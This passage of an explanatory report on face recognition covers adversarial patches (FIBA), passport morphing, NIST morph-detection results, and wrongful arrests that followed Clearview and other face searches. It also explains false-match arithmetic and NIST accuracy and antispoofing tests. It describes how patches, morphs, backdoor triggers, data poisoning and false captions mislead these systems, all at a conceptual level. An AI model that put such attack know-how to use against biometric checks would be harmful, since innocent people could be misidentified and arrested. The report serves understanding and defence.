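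The researchers then tested five commercial services, from Aliyun, Face++, ArcSoft, Huawei and Tencent, and three devices, from SenseTime, Hikvision and MoreDian. They report success rates of up to 100 percent in physical tests, including on devices that check for a live face. At least one combination of patch and system reached that maximum, but it doesn't indicate the typical success rate.

FIBA requires no access to the model or its training data, but it does require someone who is allowed to enrol a face or replace a stored one. In the paper's example, a student uploads a new picture through a university's app and sells the patch to outsiders. The researchers surveyed users, who said they were rarely supervised when they enrolled or when the system later checked their faces. The attack depends on no official looking at the picture, because the patch is visible in it.

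### Why one portrait can match two people

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a morph as two or more faces blended into one photograph. A morph works without any accessory and can look like an ordinary passport photograph. If an applicant submits a blend of her own face and an accomplice's, the passport office may issue a genuine document that both can use.

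The geometry of embeddings explains why this is possible. Let a and b be the embeddings of two people, scaled to length 1, and let s be their similarity. The direction halfway between them is m = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖, and its similarity to each of them is

m · a = m · b = (1 + s) / √(2 + 2s) = √((1 + s) / 2).

The embeddings of two unrelated people have a similarity of about 0, so the point halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to both. At a threshold of 0.5, that point matches each person, although they don't match each other. If the two look somewhat alike and have a similarity of 0.3, the halfway point's similarity to each rises to 0.81.

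Morphing software blends pictures instead of embeddings, so a real morph's embedding may not be exactly halfway between those of the two portraits, and the live pictures vary too. Suppose person A's portrait is at 0°, person B's is at 80°, and their morph is at 40°. The table compares three border-camera pictures with A's portrait and with the morph.

| Live picture | Direction | Similarity to A's portrait | Similarity to the morph |
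|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10° | 0.985 | 0.643 |
| B | 95° | −0.087 | 0.574 |
| A stranger | 170° | −0.985 | −0.643 |

At a threshold of 0.5, A's own portrait matches only A, while the morph matches both A and B. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would reject the morph, but it would also reject A with a genuine passport if ageing or bad lighting moved the live picture more than about 46° from the portrait.

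A border guard may also look at the photograph. Ngan and Grother note that a blend of a man and a woman usually resembles neither closely enough to fool an alert official. Morphs are much harder to notice when the two people are the same sex and similar in age and race.

### Accurate extractors and morphs

NIST has measured for years whether better face recognition makes this problem worse. In its *FATE MORPH* evaluation, which it last updated in January 2026, a morph succeeds if it matches both people whose faces it combines, at a threshold that lets one in 10,000 pairs of different people match. Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* reported in 2020 that more accurate algorithms were generally more likely to accept morphs. The table shows four algorithms that Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) singled out in *FRVT MORPH*.

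| Algorithm | Genuine matches missed | Morphs that matched both people |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | under 1% | 24% |
| visteam-003 | 1.2% | 39% |
| tinkoff-001 | 2.4% | 11% |
| visteam-001, designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

The finding is a tendency with exceptions. The most accurate algorithm in the table accepted fewer morphs than the second most accurate. But the algorithm that resisted morphs best failed to recognize about one in nine genuine travellers, which would be hard to tolerate at an airport.

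The latest results, which Ngan presented in May 2026, are similar. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, five leading developers had greatly reduced their rates of missed matches over seven years, while their algorithms' vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all. This supports a weaker claim than the one from 2020. Greater accuracy has not brought protection against morphs, but the report doesn't show that each gain in accuracy increased vulnerability.

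Accurate extractors probably accept morphs because they recognize people despite differences in age, lighting and pose, and so also match a person to a face that is only partly their own. They also give strangers lower scores, so an operator can lower the threshold without admitting more strangers, but a lower threshold makes it easier for a morph to pass. Ngan hopes that extractors that learn to tell twins apart will also reject morphs.

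### Detecting and preventing morphs

Automatic morph detectors come in two types. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in one photograph, such as distorted nostrils or inconsistent skin texture. Differential detectors compare the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, usually a live picture. Single-image detectors perform poorly on morphs made with software not represented in their training. Differential detectors are more consistent because they compare identities.

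Morph detectors have improved rapidly from a very low start. On a set of 323 manually made morphs, with one false alarm per 100 genuine pictures, every detector in NIST's test missed all the morphs in 2019. Two years later the best still missed 98.5 percent, but in 2022 a differential detector from the German company secunet missed only 35.7 percent. At one false alarm per 1,000, that detector missed every morph. At the 2026 talk, Ngan said a leading differential detector caught about 72 percent of morphs, again with one false alarm per 100.

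If 10,000 travellers pass through a border with such a detector and one of them carries a morph, the detector would stop about 100 honest people and have a 72 percent chance of stopping the morph carrier. NIST says the number of morphs in circulation is unknown, so an agency can't reliably calculate its ratio of false alarms to detected morphs. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

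The 2025 guidance advises agencies to choose the detector's threshold based on their risk and the number of cases their staff can investigate. An airport with little fraud might accept more missed morphs to avoid delays. A service that enrols people remotely might flag more pictures and ask the flagged applicants to appear in person.

After an alarm, an investigator can look for moles, scars or ear shapes that differ between the two pictures, or read the image file's metadata, which may even name the morphing program. At a border, the investigator can also take a new, high-quality photograph. If M is the passport picture, X the first live picture and Y the new one, the guidance expects

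s(M, X) < s(M, Y) < s(X, Y).

If s(M, Y) is still far below the normal score for two pictures of one person, and the passport is fairly new, M may be a morph. Ageing, injury or surgery can also lower the score, so a low score alone doesn't prove fraud.

A passport office can also search its own gallery. When somebody submits a morph to renew a document, older pictures of the applicant, the accomplice or both should appear at the top of the results with high but somewhat reduced scores. In NIST's experiments, this worked for renewals but not for first applications, where the office has no earlier picture of the applicant.

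Ngan and Grother, like the earlier NIST presentations, put more trust in preventing morphs than in detecting them. An agency can prevent morphs by having an attendant take the photograph or by using a photo booth that sends it directly to the agency. *NIST Symposium*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, reported that Norway and Sweden already took pictures on site and that Germany planned to do so from 2025. Morphs on passports issued before such a change remain usable until the passports expire.

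Grother and colleagues cite more than 40 morphing cases detected in Slovenia since 2020 and over 1,000 reported across the European Union. In one Slovenian case, several passengers with morphed passports had passed through automated gates before a Polish border guard noticed one of them. The passengers were trying to reach Canada as refugees and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*.

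### A gallery without enrolment

For a gallery scraped from the web, posting a picture is the only enrolment step. The safeguards that NIST recommends mostly depend on information or control that a crawler lacks.

| Safeguard | Passport office or border | Scraped gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted capture | An official or secure booth takes the picture | Whoever posts the picture chooses it |
| Comparison with a live face | The traveller stands at the gate | The probe shows somebody whose identity is unknown |
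| Comparison with earlier pictures | Previous applications under the same name | Other web pages, whose names may be wrong |
| Single-image detection | Possible, but weak on unfamiliar morphs | Possible, with the same weakness |

A morph on a public profile could therefore appear in searches for two people. Somebody could also post a picture with a FIBA patch without an insider's help, and a later search using a photo of someone else wearing the patch might lead to that page. The FIBA experiments concern access control, so they don't show how high such a picture would rank among billions of others.

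A wrong caption can lead to a misidentification even when the face match is correct. Suppose a local website publishes a photograph of the woman at the till under her neighbour's name. The detective's search finds the picture, but the name on the linked page leads the police to the neighbour. A higher threshold can't prevent this, and a better extractor may rank the misleading page even higher. An impostor who uses a copied profile picture under another name creates the same problem.

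An ordinary accuracy test treats the names on pictures as correct, so it doesn't count the right face under the wrong name as a false match. Wang and colleagues found many wrong labels in scraped training sets, which is a reason to doubt that names on the web are correct. Their finding doesn't give an error rate for PimEyes or Clearview, which link to the page where they found a picture.

AI-generated faces can mislead in two ways. A portrait of an invented person, with an invented name and biography, might happen to resemble a real woman closely enough to appear in a search for her face. A generated picture of the woman herself could match her correctly but show her somewhere she never went. Comparing embeddings can't distinguish such a picture from a photograph, because an embedding describes how a face looks, and a convincing imitation is meant to look the same.

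The operator could compare names across several pages and warn the user when they disagree. This would help with an isolated mistake, provided the pages haven't copied the same caption, but it would be less useful for somebody with only one picture online. Clearview says it can't count the individuals in its database, which suggests that it has no complete set of identities to check a new picture against. Clearview and PimEyes advertise their image totals without estimating how many pictures have a wrong name or show an invented face.

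Correcting the original page may not be enough either. Evtimov and colleagues note that a search company may keep the copy and link it has already stored, so a person who gets the website to correct a false caption may still have to persuade every operator with a copy to correct it.

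## Arrests that followed a search of scraped photographs

In the arrests described here, police searched for a suspect, got a picture of somebody else, and treated the match as an identification. Nobody attacked the software. A search can return the wrong person even when every picture in the gallery is genuine and correctly labeled.

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a US group that studies police practice, knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests after a face match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* (2026). Her count includes arrests that followed searches of government photographs as well as scraped ones. It is probably too low, because police sometimes deliberately leave these searches out of their notes, according to Nate Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in the same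 article.

### Randal Reid: one search, two warrants

In June 2022, several men used a stolen card number to buy three designer handbags for more than $12,500 at a consignment shop in Metairie, Louisiana, and the shop's cameras filmed them. Randal Quran Reid describes the investigation in his *Complaint for Damages* (2023), filed after his arrest. A detective from the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office took stills from the video and, within two weeks of getting the case, claimed to have identified three of the four suspects. On 18 July he swore that "a credible source" had told him one of the suspects was Reid, and that Reid's driving-licence photograph appeared to match the man in the video. A judge signed the arrest warrant that afternoon.

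Reid alleges that the credible source was a face search and that nothing else connected him with the theft. He lived in Georgia and says he had never been to Louisiana. The detective used almost the same words to get warrants for two other men. He described both Reid and one of these men as the heavyset man filmed on 22 June. Two men had come to the shop that day, so the description may have fitted both, but a judge could not have used it to tell them apart. The sheriff's office later recalled at least one of the other two men's warrants too.

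Police in Baton Rouge then obtained their own warrant for Reid over a similar purchase. A spokesperson said the department had "trusted the information" from Jefferson Parish and did not know what methods had produced it. On 25 November 2022, an officer in Georgia ran a random check on Reid's number plate and found both warrants, which probably looked like separate accusations although the same search had led to both.

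Reid spent six days in jail. His family hired a Louisiana lawyer, who gave the sheriff's office photographs and video of Reid on 30 November. These showed a mole that the man in the shop did not have, and Reid was 30 to 40 pounds lighter than the man. The office withdrew its warrant the same day. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to $200K settlement* reports that the office later agreed to pay $200,000.

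The comparison that freed Reid was already possible in July. Before asking for a warrant, the detective could have looked for better pictures of him or checked where he had been in June. If the affidavit had mentioned the match, the judge could have asked what supported it. The Baton Rouge police could have asked how their colleagues knew Reid's name.

The search probably used Clearview. Reid's lawyers name it only on "information and belief", meaning they had not confirmed it, but they attach an invoice from the company, which had signed a contract with the sheriff's office in 2019. However, Reader Supported News' *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed for a Week After Face Recognition Error* reports that in earlier cases the office had sent its requests to a state centre that used both Clearview and a second system, MorphoTrak. The parties settled, so no court established what the search returned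 or how high Reid ranked.

### The photograph on a fake identity card

It is clearer which search tool police used in a case from 2025. That April and May, a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who license Clearview, ran a search. It returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail* and Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

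The probe came from one of the fake cards, not from the banks' cameras. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in March 2026 that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the camera pictures, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. A fake card need not show the person who presents it, and Zibolski's explanation does not establish whose face was on this one. If the thief had copied a picture of Lipps from social media, Clearview's match was correct, and a more accurate extractor would not have prevented the arrest. Comparing Lipps with the bank videos might have prevented it whether or not the match was correct.

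According to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo's investigator considered the match uncorroborated and did not request a warrant. A Fargo detective with the same lead requested one. Lipps alleges that the detective overlooked her neck tattoo, which the woman in the videos did not have, and never checked her bank records. West Fargo police rules and state rules both forbid officers to rely on a match alone.

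US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. Gulf News attributes part of that time to unrelated probation violations. After her transfer to North Dakota, her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. She had been in custody for 163 days and says she lost her home and her car. She is suing for $10 million, and as of September 2026 no court had ruled on her claims. Fargo no longer accepts leads from West Fargo's system and has tightened its supervision of other face matches.

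### What billions of comparisons do to a low error rate

Let q be the chance that two pictures of different people score above the threshold, and N the number of pictures in the gallery. The expected number of false matches in one search is

E = q × N.

The table applies this to a gallery of a million pictures, to the 30 billion that Clearview claimed around the time of Reid's arrest, and to the 70 billion it has advertised since. The rates are illustrative and were not measured on Clearview's system.

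| False match rate per comparison | 1 million pictures | 30 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3 million | 7 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An extractor that seems almost perfect on a police force's own mugshots can therefore return thousands of strangers from the web. Clearview's index compares a probe only with the groups of pictures likely to contain a match, but this probably helps little because lookalikes tend to fall into the same groups as the person they resemble. A threshold strict enough to allow only one false match in a trillion comparisons would nearly solve the problem, but it would also reject many true matches, especially from blurred shop camera frames.

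The formula counts pictures, not people. If everybody in a gallery of 30 billion had 20 pictures there, it would cover 1.5 billion people. Suppose, to keep things simple, that either all 20 pictures of a lookalike match the probe or none do. At a rate of one in a billion, the 30 expected false matches would then belong to an average of 1.5 people, and the chance that the gallery contains at least one such lookalike would be

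1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.78.

In practice, false match rates vary from suspect to suspect. People of the same sex, age and ancestry look more alike than random pairs do, and siblings look even more alike, so some suspects have many lookalikes and others have none.

The reliability of a match also depends on how often the culprit's picture is in the gallery. If 80 percent of culprits have pictures there and the search finds 90 percent of those, an average search returns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 culprits and 1.5 lookalikes. Only about 32 percent of the people it returns are then culprits.

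Scraped pictures come from all over the world, so most lookalikes should live far from the crime, as Reid and Lipps both did. Thieves also travel, but a detective should be suspicious of a match to someone with no known link to the area, and checking for a link takes little effort.

### Somebody always comes first

A service that ranks pictures without a threshold returns results even if the culprit has never appeared online, so somebody has to decide which pictures, if any, show the suspect. In a Cleveland murder investigation, Clearview's report had eight photographs, according to Boing Boing's *Cleveland cops ruin murder case by using AI to get search warrant* (2025). Two were of Qeyeon Tolbert, whom prosecutors later charged. The others included a man cycling behind a statue in Minneapolis and a scene from a video of people tasting food from a restaurant chain.

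A similarity score can make a match look more certain than it is. In August 2024, Florida police arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant some 300 miles from his home. They had searched a government gallery, not scraped photographs. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the result as a "93% match". That figure measures similarity, not the probability that the match is right. Three people in a large gallery could each score 93 percent against the same probe image, though at most one of them could be the culprit.

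Human reviewers are supposed to catch these errors. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, cites a study in which people without special training judged matches wrongly about half the time. The centre also found only eight systems in which specialists reviewed the candidates. Reid's lawyers quote both findings in their *Complaint for Damages*. Training may have improved since 2016. But if a reviewer accepts half of the lookalikes and 90 percent of the culprits, the share of matches that are correct in the example above rises only from 32 to 46 percent.

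Reviewers also face an unusually hard task, because the software has already picked the most similar faces out of billions. The detective checked Reid's licence photograph, but it added little because it was a second picture of someone the search had selected for looking like the man in the video.

A witness can make the same mistake as the software, as Dillon's lawyers explain in the lawsuit described in Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error*. Police put the photograph of the software's candidate in a lineup with other people who broadly resemble the culprit. Because the software chose him for his close resemblance, he is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup. When the witness picks him, as the witness in this case picked Dillon, the police appear to have two pieces of evidence.

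Better evidence would come from something the face search could not have influenced, such as a payment or a phone's location. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), police in the Florida case already had number-plate camera records indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county at the time, but the application for the arrest warrant left this out.

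### Poor and enhanced probes

The probe in Dillon's case was a mobile-phone photograph of a screen, according to CBS News. Photographing a screen doesn't necessarily ruin a search, since most extractors worked well on faces refilmed from a laptop screen in an experiment by Fitzsimmons and Czajka. But security cameras often record much less detail to begin with. Reid's lawyers criticize the Jefferson Parish sheriff for setting no minimum standard for probes, such as the number of pixels or how much of the face must be visible.

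Police may want to repair a poor frame. Brightening or cropping it works with detail that the camera recorded. An AI program that sharpens or enlarges a face also adds detail learned from other people's faces. If the frame is too blurred to show the shape of the eyelids, the program draws plausible ones, and the extractor processes them like any other part of the face.

In the earlier two-number example, the woman at the till has a clean photograph at 15° and a stranger has one at 50°. Suppose a blurred frame of her lands at 30°. It scores 0.966 against her photograph and 0.940 against the stranger's, so she ranks first by a narrow margin. If enhancement moves the frame to 45°, her score drops to 0.866 and the stranger's rises to 0.996. The detective then has a sharper picture that matches the wrong person, with a higher score than the correct match had before. Enhancement could equally move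 the frame towards her photograph, but nobody can tell from the picture alone which has happened.

Zhang and colleagues' success in restoring cloaked pictures is a poor guide to enhancing blurred ones. A cloak leaves nearly all of the face's detail in place, and the network that restored Fawkes pictures best was trained on pairs of pictures with and without the cloak. Blur destroys detail, and police have no clean picture of the unknown person to compare with the result. A careful investigator would also search with the original frame and distrust any candidate who appears only after enhancement.

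### Which attacks would make this worse

None of these arrests involved an attack on the software, so the effect of deliberate attacks can only be inferred. An attack that stops the software from detecting a face should only hide the suspect, because there is nothing to search with. Glasses, forehead patches and face paint still allow a search, so the nearest lookalike may move up the ranked list in the wearer's place.

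Suppose a disguise cuts the share of culprits that the search finds from 90 to 20 percent and leaves the number of lookalikes unchanged. On average, a search then returns 0.16 culprits and 1.5 lookalikes, so fewer than one in ten of the people returned are the culprit. Strangers therefore bear more of the risk of arrest, even if the wearer only wanted to escape. Cloaking gallery pictures would have much the same effect if it worked, even though most people who use it have committed no crime.

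Impersonation would be even more dangerous, because it casts suspicion on someone the attacker may have chosen. But given the limits of the published demonstrations, it seems an unlikely way to frame a particular person in a search of billions of pictures. Decoys, morphs and false captions in the gallery are more worrying because they can put uninvolved people into the results without anyone wearing a disguise on camera, and a false caption requires no technical skill.

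An attacker would need influence over the training data to plant a backdoor. The trigger might also look odd enough in street camera footage to make a detective suspicious. Poisoning that only made the feature extractor less accurate would raise the chance of a false match per photograph for everybody. In a database of 30 billion photographs, raising that chance from one in a billion to two in a billion would add an average of 30 false matches to each search.

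The card in the Lipps case suggests a simpler method than any of these. A thief who puts a stranger's unaltered photograph on a fake card can lead the police to that stranger if they search with the photograph on the card.

### Leads or proof

Clearview and its police customers describe a match as a lead, not proof. In guidelines attached to Reid's complaint, the company calls results "indicative and not definitive" and tells customers to verify identities by further research. Under New York's police rules, officers may use a search to generate leads but not to establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds required for an arrest warrant. New Orleans had other trained investigators review each possible match. On this view, the detective caused Reid's arrest by skipping the investigation that should have followed the search.

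Searches of this kind help to solve crimes. British detectives used PimEyes to find Richard Burrows, and police in Cleveland say they found the murder weapon in Tolbert's home after a Clearview search led them to him. Clearview also cites its results in NIST's accuracy tests. West Fargo's investigator saw the match with Lipps and did not pursue it, which showed that an officer can treat a match as only a lead.

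Critics reply that the warnings don't work. After Reid's release, a deputy chief in Jefferson Parish wrote that investigators had known from the start they needed supporting evidence. North Dakota had a rule against relying on a match alone, and so did the police in Florence, Kentucky, where another wrongful arrest began. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) compares a face match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which can't establish probable cause by itself. Biometric Update reports that most of the people known to have been wrongly identified in the United States are Black.

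Both sides agree on the rule, so the dispute is about whether anyone enforces it. A judge can't ask for corroboration without knowing that a search took place. The detective in Reid's case wrote of a credible source. The ACLU of Ohio reports that police in Cleveland did not tell the judge about their search at all. Lipps alleges that police in Fargo presented an unverified match as a positive identification. Requiring police to disclose the search, the probe image and the other candidates would address this problem more directly than adding another warning to the results page.

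Police can also easily get around local limits. Biometric Update reports that New York's police, who may search only arrest and parole photographs, obtained a Clearview search through a fire marshal. The search identified a student protester from pictures of his school formal, a school play and his graduation. Fargo's police also did not operate the system that led them to Lipps.

### What courts have said

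The judge in the Cleveland case threw out the evidence from Tolbert's home because the police had misled the court that issued the search warrant. Prosecutors appealed and conceded that they would probably lose the murder case without that evidence. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* sides with the court and calls a match "just another anonymous eyewitness". The dispute was still going on in April 2026, when NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief (NACDL, 2026).

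A federal judge in Kentucky went further in November 2026. After a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque, a detective in Florence had run a clear frame from a bank's camera through facial recognition software. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the software returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook picture under another name. The Facebook picture suggests the gallery included scraped photographs, though the maker of the software is unclear. The detective swore that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools and that it matched the video. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025 and held him for 15 days. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

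The judge, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. At this stage he had to assume Osorio's account was true, so the ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't settle what happened.

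Courts have not always sided with the person arrested. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a face search and a photo lineup. The ACLU (2024) filed a brief in her lawsuit, but in August 2025 a federal court ruled for the defendants without a trial. Police had a lineup in her case, whereas the detective in Osorio's allegedly had only the match. But if a lineup counts as corroboration, police can meet the corroboration requirement with evidence that the face search has biased.

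Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches. His settlement included some, but not all, of the police policy changes he wanted, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

### Immigration enforcement

The Marshall Project's *What Happens When Your Social Media Photos End Up in the Hands of Police* (2023) listed US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among the agencies that use facial recognition. In a July 2026 Techdirt post, collected in Cushing and Masnick's *Stories about "clearview"*, Cushing writes that ICE has spent heavily on Clearview. He also discusses a leaked document, obtained by 404 Media, that lists the surveillance tools available across the agency, including phone location data and apps that can identify people by their faces.

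The errors in Reid's and Lipps's cases emerged because lawyers could take evidence to the authorities that had brought criminal charges. Immigration arrests often rest on administrative warrants, which immigration officers, not judges, sign. An officer who relies on a mistaken match may therefore not have to explain the match to a court before the arrest, and the person arrested may not learn of the search.

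## NIST's accuracy tests and the EU's robustness rule

A police force or court looking for evidence of how well a face search product resists attack will mostly find figures on accuracy. The best-known come from NIST, and vendors quote them widely. From December 2027, European Union law will require suppliers of many such systems to deal with poisoned data and adversarial images, but it doesn't specify how effective their defences must be.

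### How NIST measures identification

NIST tests face recognition in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). A separate programme covers tests that analyse the images themselves, including tests for morphs, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016).

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes the 1:N test. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run but can't read. NIST doesn't train or adjust the program, and developers don't disclose the pictures they trained it on. Developers never see the test pictures, which come from six sources: frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, webcams in detention facilities, visa applications, immigration lanes at airports, and kiosks for registered travellers. The largest gallery holds one mugshot each of 12 million people.

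The test measures two kinds of error. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) covers searches for people who are in the gallery, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers searches for people who are not:

FNIR(N, R, T) = searches that miss the enrolled person / all searches for enrolled people,

FPIR(N, T) = searches that return anybody / all searches for people not enrolled.

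N is the number of people in the gallery and T is the threshold. A search misses the enrolled person if she is not among the first R candidates or scores below T.

In what NIST calls investigation, the threshold T is zero and a human reviews a list of candidates. Such a search always returns somebody, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100 percent. In identification, the operator sets T high enough that few searches for people who are not in the database return anyone, and staff seldom look at the results.

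This distinction changes the meaning of a well-known Clearview AI marketing figure. In 2021 the company announced that its algorithm had matched mugshots with 99.85 percent accuracy in a gallery of 12 million, and that NIST had confirmed the "accuracy and reliability" of its platform. The figure comes from a test in investigation mode. The right person came first in 99.85 percent of searches for people who were in the gallery, so the figure doesn't cover searches for a culprit who isn't there.

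### The latest rankings and Clearview's entry

In mid-February 2026, an algorithm that QazSmartVision had submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories, according to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*. In August 2026, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most scenarios, including the mugshot search of 12 million people. It said its errors on border pictures had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry, but it published no error rates.

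Clearview's entry is older, submitted on 18 June 2024. NIST's result card for the algorithm, *clearviewai_002*, compares it with QazSmartVision's. The table shows the miss rates for a gallery of 1.6 million people. In the last two columns, the threshold is set so that three in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery wrongly return a match.

| Probe pictures | Clearview, right person not first | QazSmartVision, right person not first | Clearview, missed with threshold | QazSmartVision, missed with threshold |
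|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal mugshots | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| Immigration lanes | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.64% | 0.13% |
| Webcams | 0.74% | 0.51% | 1.70% | 0.57% |
| Traveller kiosks | 4.91% | 3.43% | 6.61% | 4.43% |
| Profile mugshots | 4.42% | 3.90% | 12.87% | 4.60% |

Clearview ranked between 20th and 84th among several hundred algorithms, depending on the category. In 2021 it had claimed a top-ten place in every category. It is still close to the best when a person reviews the list of candidates, but it falls behind when a score threshold has to reject people who aren't in the database. Frames from a shop camera probably resemble the images in the lower rows of the table more than the frontal mugshots at the top.

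The card may also describe a different program from the one police use. Grother and colleagues write that developers submit prototypes from their research laboratories. Clearview's then chief executive told Biometric Update that the company's platform runs entirely in the cloud (*Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*). Clearview can therefore replace the extractor without customers installing anything.

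### From 1.6 million portraits to 70 billion web pictures

Grother and colleagues show how to convert an FPIR into a false match rate per comparison. They searched a gallery of 12 million for 331,201 people who were not in it, which amounts to almost 4 trillion comparisons. An FPIR of 0.25 percent means about 828 false positives, or roughly one per five billion comparisons.

For Clearview's card, the same calculation gives

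0.003 / 1,600,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 530 million. If Clearview kept that threshold and searched 70 billion pictures of the same kind, each search would return about 130 false matches on average. To keep the FPIR at 0.3 percent, the company would need a threshold that lets only one in 23 trillion comparisons match by mistake. Even the 4 trillion comparisons in NIST's test are too few to measure such a rate.

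These are rough figures. Grother and colleagues warn that the conversion strictly holds only for programs that compare the probe with every picture. Clearview's index skips most of them. Many of the 130 matches could also be pictures of the same few lookalikes. But NIST found that tightening the threshold beyond a certain point makes miss rates rise rapidly, because poor or old pictures of the right person score no higher than good pictures of twins and lookalikes. In 2021, at an FPIR of one in 1,000 and with 12 million people enrolled, the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5 percent of enrolled people, and all the others missed more than 8 percent.

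NIST's galleries are also much cleaner than the web. In 2020 its staff removed some unsuitable pictures from the mugshot sets, including faces on T-shirts, tattoos of faces and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. Removing them makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but a web crawler routinely collects such pictures. Grother and colleagues advise adding an allowance for unusable pictures to all the miss rates they report. The 2019 edition of the test included 2.5 million press and amateur photographs, which are closer to what Clearview searches, but the six sources used in 2021 did not include them.

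An attendant also supervised most of the mugshots, a safeguard against decoys and false names that a scraped gallery lacks.

### Attacks that an accuracy score doesn't reveal

None of NIST's six image sources includes pictures of people wearing glasses, forehead patches or face paint designed to fool facial recognition. A vendor can therefore rank highly with an extractor that such disguises easily defeat. In the face paint experiment by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, IResNet50 and one version of FaceNet were almost equally accurate on unpainted faces, but their accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points with the most effective pattern.

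A backdoor is even harder to notice. Chen and colleagues' poisoned network would have scored the same as a clean one on an accuracy test whose photographs showed no purple sunglasses. NIST can't examine the training pictures either, since developers keep them secret. It could find a trigger only if one happened to appear in its own test photographs.

Vendors can obscure this gap by using the word "robustness" differently from researchers who study adversarial attacks. IDEMIA Public Security presents its result with 12 million people as proof of "robustness", meaning that accuracy holds up in a large gallery. The researchers use the word for accuracy that holds up when somebody is trying to reduce it.

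### What antispoofing tests add

Some tests do involve a deliberate attacker, including tests of antispoofing programs. These programs check whether the face in front of the camera is live or a copy, such as a print, a screen image or a mask. The term for this in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107 is presentation attack detection, and the standard's third part covers testing and reporting. Testers count how often the program accepts an attack and how often it rejects a genuine user. They need both numbers because a program could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

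NIST based its own test on this standard, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* reported. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 programs that work on ordinary two-dimensional pictures and don't ask the user to do anything, such as turn her head. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concludes that the best programs catch most spoofs and that combining several works better still.

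Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three programs in that part of the test wrongly rejected fewer than 5 percent of genuine users, and it describes higher rates as unworkable. At an entrance that 2,000 employees use each day, a 5 percent rate would mean 100 people wrongly rejected daily.

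The US Department of Homeland Security has run a separate test in conditions closer to everyday use and published the results without the vendors' names. One company, ID R&D, then told Biometric Update that its program was the one that had caught every spoof while meeting the limit for rejecting genuine users on both Android phones in the test. Buyers can learn how a product did only if its vendor tells them, and a vendor with poor results has little reason to do so.

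Good antispoofing doesn't protect against most of the attacks worn on the face. Someone with patterned glasses or painted cheeks is still a live person in front of the camera, so a program that accepts her as live is correct. The patches in the FIBA experiments also worked on devices that check for a live face. Some antispoofing networks may reject a strange pattern anyway, as AENet often rejected the small coloured square in Le Roux and colleagues' pipeline, but a vendor would have to test that separately. Antispoofing also doesn't apply when a detective uploads a stored frame, because there is no live person to check.

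### What the EU AI Act requires

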